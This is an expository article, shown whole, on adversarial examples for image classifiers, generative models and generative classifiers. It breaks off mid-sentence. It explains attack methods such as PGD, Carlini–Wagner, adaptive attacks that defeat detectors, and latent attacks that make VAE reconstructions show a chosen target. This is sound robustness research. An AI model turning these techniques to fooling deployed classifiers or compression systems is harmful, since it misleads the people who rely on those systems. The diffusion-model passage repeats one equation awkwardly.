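# Adversarial Examples for Generative Models and for Classifiers Built on Them

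## Adversarial examples, generative models and generative classifiers

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, although a person would see no relevant change. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture from its pixel values. In the standard illustration, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, a neural network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When each pixel value is shifted by 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 1, the same network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

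Generative models learn the distribution of the data. They can compress images, estimate how probable an image is and synthesise new ones. Attackers can cause errors in these models, as they can in classifiers. Generative models can also classify an image by modelling the images of each class separately and choosing the class under which the image is most probable. Researchers have long hoped that such classifiers would be harder to fool, but the evidence is mixed.

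Many of the experiments use two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so an image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the usual large benchmark, has 1,000 classes and much bigger pictures.

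### Attacks and budgets

An attacker adds a change δ to an image x with correct label y, aiming to make the classifier give x + δ a label other than y while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε, the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives essentially this definition of an adversarial example. The budget requires a measure of size, and the two most common are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

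On CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed both for its public benchmark, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still uses them. The two budgets allow different changes. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Conversely, an ℓ2 attacker may change one colour value in one pixel by the full 0.5, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

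Both numbers are conventions, meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) disputes the ℓ∞ figure, arguing that simple detectors spot changes of 8/255 almost perfectly. MNIST experiments often allow much larger changes, of 0.3 per pixel. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that the limit cannot sensibly exceed 0.5 per pixel, because an attacker could then turn every picture into the same flat grey.

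An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Most evaluations assume white-box access in order to test the worst case.

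The workhorse of white-box attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and the gradient of that loss, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel. Against an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss.
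3. Wherever the accumulated change exceeds the budget, cut it back to the limit. Then repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with L for the loss and Π for the cutting back:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) ]

A targeted version instead lowers the loss for the chosen wrong label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and cruder attack, takes a single step of size ε. Taking more steps made the attack stronger in CIFAR-10 tests by Mądry and colleagues, who trained a network on PGD examples to make it resistant, a procedure known as adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty, with the same budget of 8/255 for each attack.

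*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduces an attack that looks for the smallest change that works, with no fixed budget. It minimises the length of δ plus a weighted penalty for failing to reach the target label. The boundary attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) uses no gradients. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and takes random steps towards the original, keeping only those that leave the label wrong.

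The examples so far all involve an altered image that stays close to an original. Models can also fail on unnatural inputs, which are unlike any real data, by giving a confident label or a high probability to noise, a flat colour or a blend of two photographs. Carlini and Wagner distinguish the two categories for audio. Sounds that a speech recogniser recognises as commands, but that people do not hear as speech, are strictly not adversarial examples because they resemble no original input. The distinction matters more for generative models, since a model of the data should give noise a low probability whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

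### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every change the budget permits. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size, so papers report accuracy under particular attacks. Croce and colleagues stress that this is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower it. Certification methods prove a lower bound, which is often very pessimistic.

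Croce and colleagues run a fixed suite of attacks called AutoAttack to make the upper bounds comparable. It combines four attacks: two self-tuning variants of PGD, one attack that minimises the size of the change, and one black-box attack. On the RobustBench leaderboard, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with no defence has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under attack, for both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. Any robust accuracy well above zero is therefore an achievement, provided the figure is accurate.

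Defences against adversarial examples have often only appeared to work, usually because of gradient masking. The defence hides or corrupts the gradients that attacks follow, so the attacks fail but the adversarial examples remain. Rounding the input can do this, as can saturating the network's outputs until the gradient vanishes. Defensive distillation is the classic case. It trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then broke it on 100% of images by using a better-chosen loss. The pattern continued for years. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a batch of defences that other researchers circumvented shortly after a major conference accepted them in 2018.

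If adding a small random step before the gradient step makes an attack stronger, the gradient is probably misleading. The boundary attack needs only the final label, so masked gradients do not stop it, and it is a useful cross-check even when white-box access is available.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence, including any detector that screens inputs. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. If it contains a step with no gradient, the attacker substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If a detector rejects suspicious inputs, the attacker adds the detector's score to the loss and searches for an image that passes the detector but is still misclassified. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows a checklist by Carlini and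 colleagues (2019) that begins with adaptive attacks and also includes using a variety of attacks and verifying that each has converged.

RobustBench admits only models with usable gradients, deterministic outputs and no optimisation loop at prediction time, because standard attacks are unreliable on other models. Many generative classifiers draw random samples for every prediction, and some run an optimisation for every image. Their robustness figures therefore depend heavily on how much effort went into designing an attack for each model.

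### Five families of generative model

The likelihood of an input x is the probability density p(x) that a generative model assigns to it. For images this number is extremely small, so papers usually report bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of values in the image. A lower figure means the image is more probable. With pixel values stored at 256 levels, a model that treats all images as equally likely scores exactly 8. A model that scores 3 on a CIFAR-10 image could in principle compress it from 3,072 bytes to about 1,150. A difference of one bit per dimension on CIFAR-10 changes the probability by a factor of 2 to the power 3,072.

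*Deep Generative Modelling* (Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues, 2021) surveys the main families of generative models from before diffusion models became dominant in image synthesis. Generative adversarial networks, one of these families, produce images but do not give a likelihood, so they cannot serve directly as the kind of classifier discussed here. Five other families give a likelihood or something close to one.

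A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder turns an image x into a distribution q(z|x) over latent codes z, which are short internal vectors, and the decoder p(x|z) rebuilds an image from a code. The exact likelihood would require a sum over all possible codes, which is out of reach, so training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

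The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, averaged over codes drawn from the encoder. The second penalises the encoder's distribution over codes by how much it differs from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. For each input, a VAE gives a code, a reconstruction and a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

A normalising flow gets the exact value by using only invertible operations. It maps each image to a point z = f(x) of the same dimension, under a simple density such as a Gaussian, and corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes space:

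log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The price is a restricted architecture, since every layer must be invertible and its determinant cheap to compute.

Autoregressive models also give exact likelihoods. They put the pixels in a fixed order and predict each from those before it, so log p(x) is the sum of log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over all pixels. Large language models do the same with words. Scoring an existing image can be fast, but the model generates a new image one value at a time.

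An energy-based model assigns each input x a number E(x), called its energy, and sets p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where the constant Z makes the total probability equal one. Z is generally impossible to compute, so one can calculate how much more probable one image is than another, but not the likelihood of either. This may not hurt classification, since Z cancels in comparisons between classes if one energy function E(x, y) covers them all.

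Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training takes a clean image, mixes in Gaussian noise ε at a random strength t,

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

A diffusion model mixes an input x₀ with Gaussian noise ε to get xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, where ᾱₜ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise grows, and trains a network to predict ε from xₜ. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as refining coarse structure into fine detail. No single pass through the network gives an exact likelihood, but a weighted average of the denoising errors gives an evidence lower bound (ELBO), and a classifier can compare that average across classes.

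### Classifying with Bayes' rule

A discriminative classifier, which is what nearly every deployed image classifier is, models p(y|x) directly: pixels in, label probabilities out. A generative classifier models p(x|y), the distribution of images within each class, and obtains the label probabilities from Bayes' rule:

p(yᵢ|x) = p(x|yᵢ) p(yᵢ) / Σⱼ p(x|yⱼ) p(yⱼ)

Here p(yᵢ) is the prior, the frequency of class i before one looks at the image. If all classes are equally common, the rule reduces to choosing the class with the highest likelihood. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) notes that the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes, from ten likelihoods for each CIFAR-10 image to a thousand for each ImageNet image. For an attacker who needs gradients of all the class scores, the computation at every step grows in the same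 proportion.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trace generative classifiers to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936 and attribute their long neglect to the lack of good generative models. Naive Bayes, the best-known example, treats pixels as independent of each other given the class, which is a very poor assumption for photographs. The paper's classifiers, built from diffusion models for images and autoregressive models for text, beat discriminative baselines on five benchmarks in which the test data differ systematically from the training data. These results are encouraging, but nobody chose those differences to cause errors, and the paper cites evidence that adversarial robustness does not carry over to such shifts.

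A generative classifier estimates the probability of the input itself, which a discriminative classifier does not. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, explain this difference using logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into label probabilities. A logit in a generative classifier is log p(x, y), the log-probability of image x occurring together with label y, whereas a logit in a discriminative network has no clear meaning of its own. Summing p(x, y) over all labels gives p(x), the probability of the input.

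Bayes' rule then divides that information out. Suppose two classes, airplanes and frogs, are equally common, and real images of either have a log-likelihood around −6,400 (in natural logarithms, about three bits per dimension on CIFAR-10). An unusual input has a log-likelihood of −9,000 under "airplane" and −9,010 under "frog". Both values are far below those of real images, yet the rule returns "airplane" with 99.995% confidence because it uses only the difference of ten. To make use of the low likelihood, the classifier needs a detection threshold, a value of p(x) below which it refuses to give a label. Such a threshold catches attacks only if adversarial examples lie away from the region where real data occur (the off-manifold conjecture) and the model's density estimates are accurate enough to detect this.

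## The argument that modelling each class makes a classifier robust

The hope that generative classifiers resist attack rests on four premises:

1. Adversarial examples lie where real data are rare.
2. A good density model gives such inputs a low likelihood.
3. A few irrelevant features cannot flip the label if the model has to account for the whole input.
4. One can compute the likelihoods accurately enough, even when an attacker has chosen the input.

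If all four premises hold, the classifier either gives a slightly altered image the same label as the original or rejects it. Rejection depends on premises 1 and 2, a correct label depends mainly on premise 3, and both depend on premise 4.

### Where real data are rare

Premise 1, the off-manifold conjecture, comes from the paper that named adversarial examples, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found imperceptible changes that fooled every image network they studied. Heavy random noise did much less damage. Even when it made a set of MNIST digits barely legible, about half were still classified correctly. They concluded that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that this does not explain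 why training would create such pockets.

"Low probability" is also ambiguous. An accurate classifier makes few mistakes on natural images, so the inputs it gets wrong have a small total probability by definition. But a detector needs the density to be low at each adversarial example, which a small total probability doesn't guarantee.

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) gives the usual reason for believing the stronger claim. Many researchers think that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. A meaningful change, such as turning the object, moves the image along the surface. An adversarial change has no meaning to a person, so it must move the image off the surface. This does not strictly follow, since real photographs are full of meaningless variation such as sensor noise. *Prior Networks for Detection of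 Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also points out that two real images may lie close together while the classifier gets only one of them right, an exception that no defence can remove. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), attacks confined to an approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks that left it.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) tested premises 1 and 2 together. They trained PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and then attacked a separate classifier with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. To judge an input, they compared its likelihood under PixelCNN with the likelihoods of the N training images. The input's p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1), where T is the number of training images no more probable than the input. With 50,000 training images, an input for which T is 499 gets a p-value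 of about 0.01.

The attacked images had systematically lower likelihoods than clean ones, although PixelCNN had no information about the classifier or the attacks. The separation was clearest for attacks that make larger changes, such as FGSM, and weaker for the Carlini–Wagner attack. But random noise also lowered the likelihood, without reducing accuracy as much. A low likelihood was therefore a sign that an image had been altered, but it did not explain the classifier's errors.

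These attacks were not designed to get past PixelCNN either. Song and colleagues also built a complete defence that uses PixelCNN to clean images before classifying them. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reduced this defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to below 10%.

Testing premise 1 on its own is harder, because nobody knows the true density of photographs. If a learned model gives an adversarial example a high likelihood, either the example lies among real data or the model is wrong, and the likelihood alone is not enough to tell which. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) avoids this problem by using synthetic data from a known process.

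### Accounting for the whole image

A discriminative classifier can ignore most of an image and rely on whatever happens to predict the label. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) tests the hope that a model of each class might be harder to fool because it cannot discard any information in the input. *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) presents the same idea in terms of features. An image labelled "bus" should contain the parts of a bus. If a model can generate cats, with their four legs and pointed ears, we can check whether those features would produce the image in question.

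A simplified version of their classifier shows how this could protect the label. Suppose each class model can generate a certain range of images, and the classifier picks the class that can generate the closest match to the input, measured in ℓ2 distance. Let that distance be d₁ for the correct class and d₂ for the best-matching wrong class. A change of size ε alters each distance by at most ε, so the label cannot flip as long as

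d₁ + ε < d₂ − ε, that is, ε < (d₂ − d₁) / 2

If the image is at distance 3 from the correct class and 7 from the wrong one, no change smaller than 2 can alter the label. Schott and colleagues derive such a guarantee for their model.

The protection comes from the gap between the classes, though, and modelling the whole image does not ensure a wide gap. Anything equally probable under every class, such as a background common to all classes, adds the same amount to every class score and cancels when the classifier compares them. Modelling that background perfectly therefore does not make the classifier more robust, because the attacker still needs to change only what distinguishes the classes.

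The guarantee also depends on premise 4, because it assumes that the classifier finds each closest match. A VAE's score is the ELBO, which is lower than the true log-likelihood by an amount that depends on how well the encoder handles the input. An attacker who misleads the encoder can therefore lower the correct class's score without making the image any less probable under that class. The encoder is itself a neural network open to adversarial perturbation, so Schott and colleagues use it only during training and replace it at prediction time with a direct search for the best latent code.

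Fetaya and colleagues avoid the problem by using normalising flows, which give exact likelihoods. These are exact only under the model, though, so they will still be wrong if the flow has learned a poor density for photographs.

### Correct labels and rejection

Discussions of generative classifiers often conflate two claims, that the classifier will label an altered image correctly and that it will reject the image as abnormal. These abilities can differ greatly in practical usefulness. A mail-sorting machine can pass a rejected envelope to a clerk, but a self-driving car still has to act after rejecting an image. Song and colleagues make the general point that detection alone is often not enough.

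Li and colleagues studied whether generative classifiers resist attacks better, and their argument is mostly about rejecting altered inputs. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". Under a perfect generative model, either the picture is truly ambiguous or the joint log-probability of the picture and the label "dog" is abnormally low. They therefore reject inputs whose log-probability is more than a chosen number of standard deviations below the average for the training data. One version of the test uses log p(x), and another uses log p(x, y) for the predicted label y. The classifier and the detector share a single model, so the attacker cannot exploit a mismatch between the features they use.

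If the model is accurate and the input unambiguous, an image that passes the test should have the right label. The classifier should therefore either label an input correctly or reject it, which is a weaker guarantee than always labelling it correctly.

Many researchers have regarded detection as the easier goal. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the difference is smaller than it looks. Call a detector robust at distance ε if it labels the original image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. From any such detector one can build a classifier with no reject option that is robust at distance ε/2:

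1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 of the input for anything the detector accepts, and use that label instead.

The search always finds an image, because the original lies within ε/2 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds lies within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε.

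The search is generally intractable for a neural network, so the theorem does not supply a practical defence, but it is useful for checking claims. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 implies a classifier, possibly a very slow one, with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known figure without extra training data was about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. That alone does not prove the claims false, but earlier re-evaluations, one of which he co-wrote, had already broken many of these detectors completely. A claim that a generative classifier's likelihood threshold catches every attack deserves as much suspicion as a claimed breakthrough in robust classification.

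### An example with two normal distributions

Let the input be a single number x. Class A follows a normal distribution with mean −1, class B one with mean +1. Both have variance 1, and the classes are equally common. The log-odds in favour of B are

log p(x|B) − log p(x|A) = [ (x + 1)² − (x − 1)² ] / 2 = 2x

A generative classifier that has learned both densities gives log-odds of 2x. So does logistic regression, a discriminative classifier, after training on enough of the same data. At x = 20 both give log-odds of 40, which is odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of B, even though almost no member of either class lies near 20.

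Unlike logistic regression, the generative classifier also computes the input's log-density under each class. At x = 20 this is −0.92 − 19²/2, or about −181, for B and about −221 for A. Bayes' rule keeps only the difference, here 40, as with the airplane and the frog. But a real member of B has an average log-density of about −1.4, so with a threshold three standard deviations below that average, at about −3.5, the classifier would reject the input.

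Schott and colleagues instead modify Bayes' rule so that confidence itself falls far from the data. Leaving aside a scaling factor, they add a small constant η to each likelihood:

p(B|x) = ( p(x|B) + η ) / ( p(x|A) + p(x|B) + 2η )

With η = 0.001, the probability of B at x = 1 drops only from 88.1% to 87.9%. At x = 20 it drops from nearly 100% to 50%, because both likelihoods are negligible next to η.

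Neither remedy helps with an input that moves from −0.5 to +0.5. The label flips from A to B, and the log-density of B at the new point is −1.04, which is higher than average for a real member of B. The classifier is right to give B only 73% here, because inputs between the two means are ambiguous, but an adversarial photograph is not ambiguous to a person. The density can give a warning only if the photograph is more like x = 20 than x = 0.5, and the only basis for that is premise 1.

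### The Boltzmann-machine test of 2014

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested a generative model before most of this argument had been written. They attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If a unit sums n inputs multiplied by weights whose average magnitude is m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. On MNIST, with n = 784, ε = 0.25 and m = 0.05, the sum changes by almost 10. Linear models also become more confident the further an input lies from the training data, as logistic regression does at x = 20.

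They thought generative training might help in two ways. It could constrain the training process more tightly, or teach the model to tell real data from fake and be confident only about real data.

To find out, they used a deep Boltzmann machine, an energy-based model with several layers of hidden units. *Joint Training of Deep Boltzmann Machines for Classification* (Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio, 2013) had introduced multi-prediction training, which trains all the layers at once. It hides a random subset of the input values and adjusts the model to predict them from the rest. The model makes these predictions through a series of approximate inference steps. *Cross-Block Conditioning in Deep Boltzmann Machines for Statistical Data Fusion* (2026) describes the principle as training the parameters for the inference procedure that will run at test time.

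The multi-prediction machine suited this test because its inference procedure had usable gradients and it classified MNIST digits well by itself. Other generative models either lacked usable gradients or needed a separate discriminative classifier to do well, and an attack might have fooled only that classifier. The multi-prediction machine's error rate was 0.88% on clean images and 97.5% on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25.

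| Model (MNIST, ε = 0.25) | Error on adversarial examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Multi-prediction Boltzmann machine | 97.5% | not given |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout network with adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The generative model did worse than a maxout network, a discriminative network, with no defence, and far worse than a maxout network with adversarial training. The RBF network, which responds strongly only near learned points, mislabelled more than half of the adversarial examples, but with so little confidence that a threshold could have rejected nearly all its mistakes.

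In discussing their experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that being generative "is not alone sufficient" and that some other form of generative training might still confer resistance. In their summary, they stated without qualification that models of the input distribution are not resistant. The experiment tested one model on one dataset, so it supports only the more cautious conclusion.

The test also measured only whether the labels were correct. It set no likelihood threshold and did not report the machine's confidence in its mistakes, so it did not examine the idea that a generative model would be confident only about real data. The cause of the failure is also uncertain, because the gradients passed through an approximate inference procedure. The attack may have exploited that approximation (premise 4) rather than the machine's model of the digits (premise 3).

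## Attacks on models that encode and reconstruct images

The Boltzmann machine may have failed because its inference was approximate. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also relies on approximate inference, since its encoder estimates an image's latent code in a single pass. An attacker can target that estimate directly, even if the model doesn't classify images.

When there is no label, the natural criterion for a successful attack is that the reconstruction shows something other than the input. For example, a person sees a 5 in the input image, but the decoder reconstructs a 0 from its code.

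### A sender and a receiver who share a model

*Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes how someone might profit from attacking a VAE that two people share to save bandwidth. The sender encodes each picture and transmits only the latent code, from which the receiver's decoder rebuilds the picture. The attacker cannot alter the transmitted data but has a copy of the model and can show the sender a picture, for instance on a web page. The sender sees a kitten and passes it on, but the receiver sees a request to pay money into the attacker's account. The same could happen when a surveillance system compresses video for storage and another program analyses it later. *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders* (Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle, 2018) imagines a contract that the receiver's decoder rebuilds as a different one. These scenarios are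 hypothetical, and both groups attacked research models rather than a working compression system.

Kos and colleagues write the whole model as G(x) = f_dec(f_enc(x)), the decoder applied to the encoder's output. Given an original image x and a target class yₜ, the attacker looks for the altered image x* that solves

minimise L(x, x*) subject to ORACLE(G(x*)) = yₜ

Here L is a distance between images, and ORACLE is any reliable judge of an image's class. A person can judge a handful of images, but an attacker who wants thousands has to train a classifier. The definition assumes that the model reconstructs ordinary images in the right class and that the attacker has some examples of the target class. The classes can also be less obvious ones, such as handwriting styles, since a forger might want the same digits in a different handwriting.

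### Three ways to find the altered image

The constraint is awkward to optimise, so Kos and colleagues replace it with a loss 𝓛 that falls as the reconstruction approaches the target:

minimise λ · L(x, x*) + 𝓛(x*)

A larger λ keeps the altered image closer to the original. The three attacks differ only in 𝓛.

The classifier attack turns the problem back into the familiar one of fooling a classifier:

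1. Freeze the weights of the encoder and decoder.
2. Train a small classifier that predicts the label from the latent code.
3. Search for an x* whose code the classifier assigns to the target class, using its ordinary loss, −log p(yₜ | f_enc(x*)).
4. Decode that code and see what comes out.

The second attack alters the ELBO, the VAE's own training objective. The attacker picks a target image xₜ and computes its reconstruction x̂ₜ once. The reconstruction term of the ELBO normally compares the input with its own reconstruction. Here it compares x̂*, the reconstruction of the altered image, with x̂ₜ:

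𝓛(x*) = KL( q(z|x*) ‖ p(z) ) + H( x̂ₜ, x̂* )

H is the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between the two reconstructions. Every step of the search must run both the encoder and the decoder, which makes this attack slow.

The latent attack ignores the decoder. It encodes the target image to get zₜ and then looks for an altered image with nearly the same code:

𝓛(x*) = ‖ zₜ − f_enc(x*) ‖₂

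If the codes match, the reconstructions also match, because the decoder receives only the code. The attacker can also average the codes of several target images, for example to get a digit with thin strokes when no single suitable image is available.

### What the attacks achieved

Kos and colleagues report results mainly for a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with a second network that scores how real the reconstructions look. It produces sharper pictures than a plain VAE. Besides MNIST, they used SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CelebA (celebrities' faces). To count successes automatically, they reconstructed each altered image, encoded the reconstruction again and classified the new code. An attack counted as successful if the label matched the target.

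| Attack | Mean ℓ2 change, MNIST | Mean ℓ2 change, SVHN | Seconds per 1,000 MNIST examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 1.77 | 277 |
| Altered ELBO | 3.68 | 2.36 | 734 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 2.80 | 236 |

On MNIST, the latent attack succeeded in 100% of cases when the target was a 0, a 2 or a 6, whatever the source digit. When the target was an 8, it never produced an 8, although every reconstruction changed class for eight of the nine source digits. The choice of target image probably caused this failure, since aiming at the average code of all 8s gave success rates between 12% and 100%, depending on the source digit. The altered-ELBO attack did about as well as the latent attack on MNIST. Random noise of similar size left the reconstructions essentially unchanged.

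The classifier attack reduced the attached classifier's accuracy to between 0% and 2%, with nearly every error matching the target. But when the target was a 4, none of the reconstructions counted as a 4, and most looked like a 5. Kos and colleagues attribute this to the attached classifier, which sometimes gives confident labels to codes far from those of any real image. The attack only has to cross the classifier's decision boundary, so it can end at a code that the decoder can't turn into a recognisable image. The latent attack avoids this problem by aiming at a code known to decode well.

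On SVHN, the classifier attack failed at every setting tried. The latent attack's success rate ranged from 5% (turning a 1 into an 8) to 99% (turning a 4 into a 5), while the altered-ELBO attack's was at most 13% for any pair of digits. When the researchers inspected 100 reconstructions meant to be zeros, they found about 85 convincing after the latent attack and about 5 after the altered-ELBO attack. By the automatic measure, the latent attack succeeded only 48% to 71% of the time for the same target digit, so the automatically measured percentages are rough.

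Faces have no natural classes, so the CelebA results rest on visual judgement alone. Most reconstructions closely resembled the target face, and here the altered-ELBO attack did slightly better than the latent attack.

### Harder to attack than classifiers

At about the same time, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with a similar latent attack. They measured the difference between codes by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions that the encoder outputs. They ran the attack on 25 pairs of original and target images from each dataset, MNIST and SVHN, at 100 settings of the distortion penalty.

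Distortions of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the reconstructions. As the distortion grew, the output moved closer to the target almost in proportion, until the codes of the distorted input and the target matched and the attack could not improve further. The researchers found no point at which a small extra change would suddenly flip the output, though they had hoped to.

Classifiers do show such a jump, which Tabacof and colleagues traced to the final conversion of logits to probabilities. The logits also move in proportion to the distortion, but the conversion is steep in the middle. Suppose an attack on a two-class classifier moves the difference between the logits evenly from −6 to +6. During the middle third of the attack, the probability of the wrong label climbs from 12% to 88%. The attacker can stop as soon as the label changes, whereas a reconstruction halfway to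 the target is usually a poor image.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues turned these trade-off curves into a score. One axis shows how far the attack has moved the input, where 1 is the full distance from the original to the target image. The other shows how far the output still is from the target, where 1 means no progress. The score is the area under the curve, which is near 1 for a resistant model and near 0 for a fragile one. A plain VAE scored 0.25 on average under latent attacks. If the trade-off is a straight line until it levels off, that score corresponds to moving the input half the distance to the target, which is as far as an even blend of the two images is from the original. No attack on any of their models reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

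DRAW, a model that paints an image in several steps and attends to one region at a time, scored 0.95 under latent attacks but only 0.47 under attacks on its output. A model that resists one attack may therefore still be vulnerable to another, as with classifiers.

The two groups' results are compatible. Kos and colleagues showed that attacks on autoencoders are possible, while the other group showed that they require more distortion than attacks on classifiers. The table above supports both claims. SVHN images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, so if the pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean change of 2.80 is more than five times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Kos and colleagues displayed twelve altered SVHN images, of which two looked like zeros to a person and two more could pass for either digit. Those four are hardly adversarial examples, since the changes affected which digit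 a person would see. Kos and colleagues also found that the classifier they attached to the generative model was easier to fool than the model itself.

The criteria for success also differ. Kos and colleagues count any reconstruction in the target class as a success, so if the target is a 0, any 0 counts. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues point out that their own measure is stricter, because it requires the output to look like one particular target image.

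Tabacof and colleagues could only blur the reconstruction when they attacked the output directly, but Kos and colleagues found their similar altered-ELBO attack very effective on MNIST and CelebA. The details of the optimisation may explain the difference. When Kos and colleagues tested a single FGSM step on the altered ELBO, it did not change the class of any of 100 VAE reconstructions.

Later work weakened the reassuring conclusion. In *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) attacked NVAE, a deep VAE with many layers of latent codes, on 45 pairs of CelebA images. They altered each input to match only the target's top-level codes, assuming that the lower levels hold fine detail. They measured similarity with a perceptual score on which 1 means identical. When they attacked the top two levels, the altered inputs scored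 0.97 against the originals, so the change was slight. The reconstructions scored 0.65 against the target's reconstruction and only 0.25 against the original's. They took on the target's hairstyle, smile and face direction, but were not exact copies.

Kuzina and colleagues also computed variants of the negative ELBO for these inputs, and the values were always higher for attacked images than for real ones. A detector might use this difference, although the attack was not designed to avoid it. The higher values don't prove that the attacked images are improbable, because misleading the encoder is enough to lower the ELBO, as it can be in VAE-based classifiers. Image-synthesis models that work on latent codes also have a vulnerable encoder.

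### Narrow codes and sensitive encoders

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019) state in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* that an attack can succeed only if a small change to the image moves the code a long way, or a small change to the code alters the reconstruction a lot. Both are likely when the encoder's distribution q(z|x) is very narrow. Training then rewards accurate reconstruction without requiring neighbouring codes to represent similar images, and the model can behave like a lookup table.

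An encoder might represent each image as a single number, with a shoe at 0.50 and a shirt at 0.51. If it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, the decoder can tell the two apart. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the decoder gets much the same codes for both and cannot reconstruct either one properly. Training must then move the shoe and the shirt apart and fill the space between them with intermediate images.

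The encoder's sensitivity has a precise form. For a small change δ, the mean code μ moves approximately linearly,

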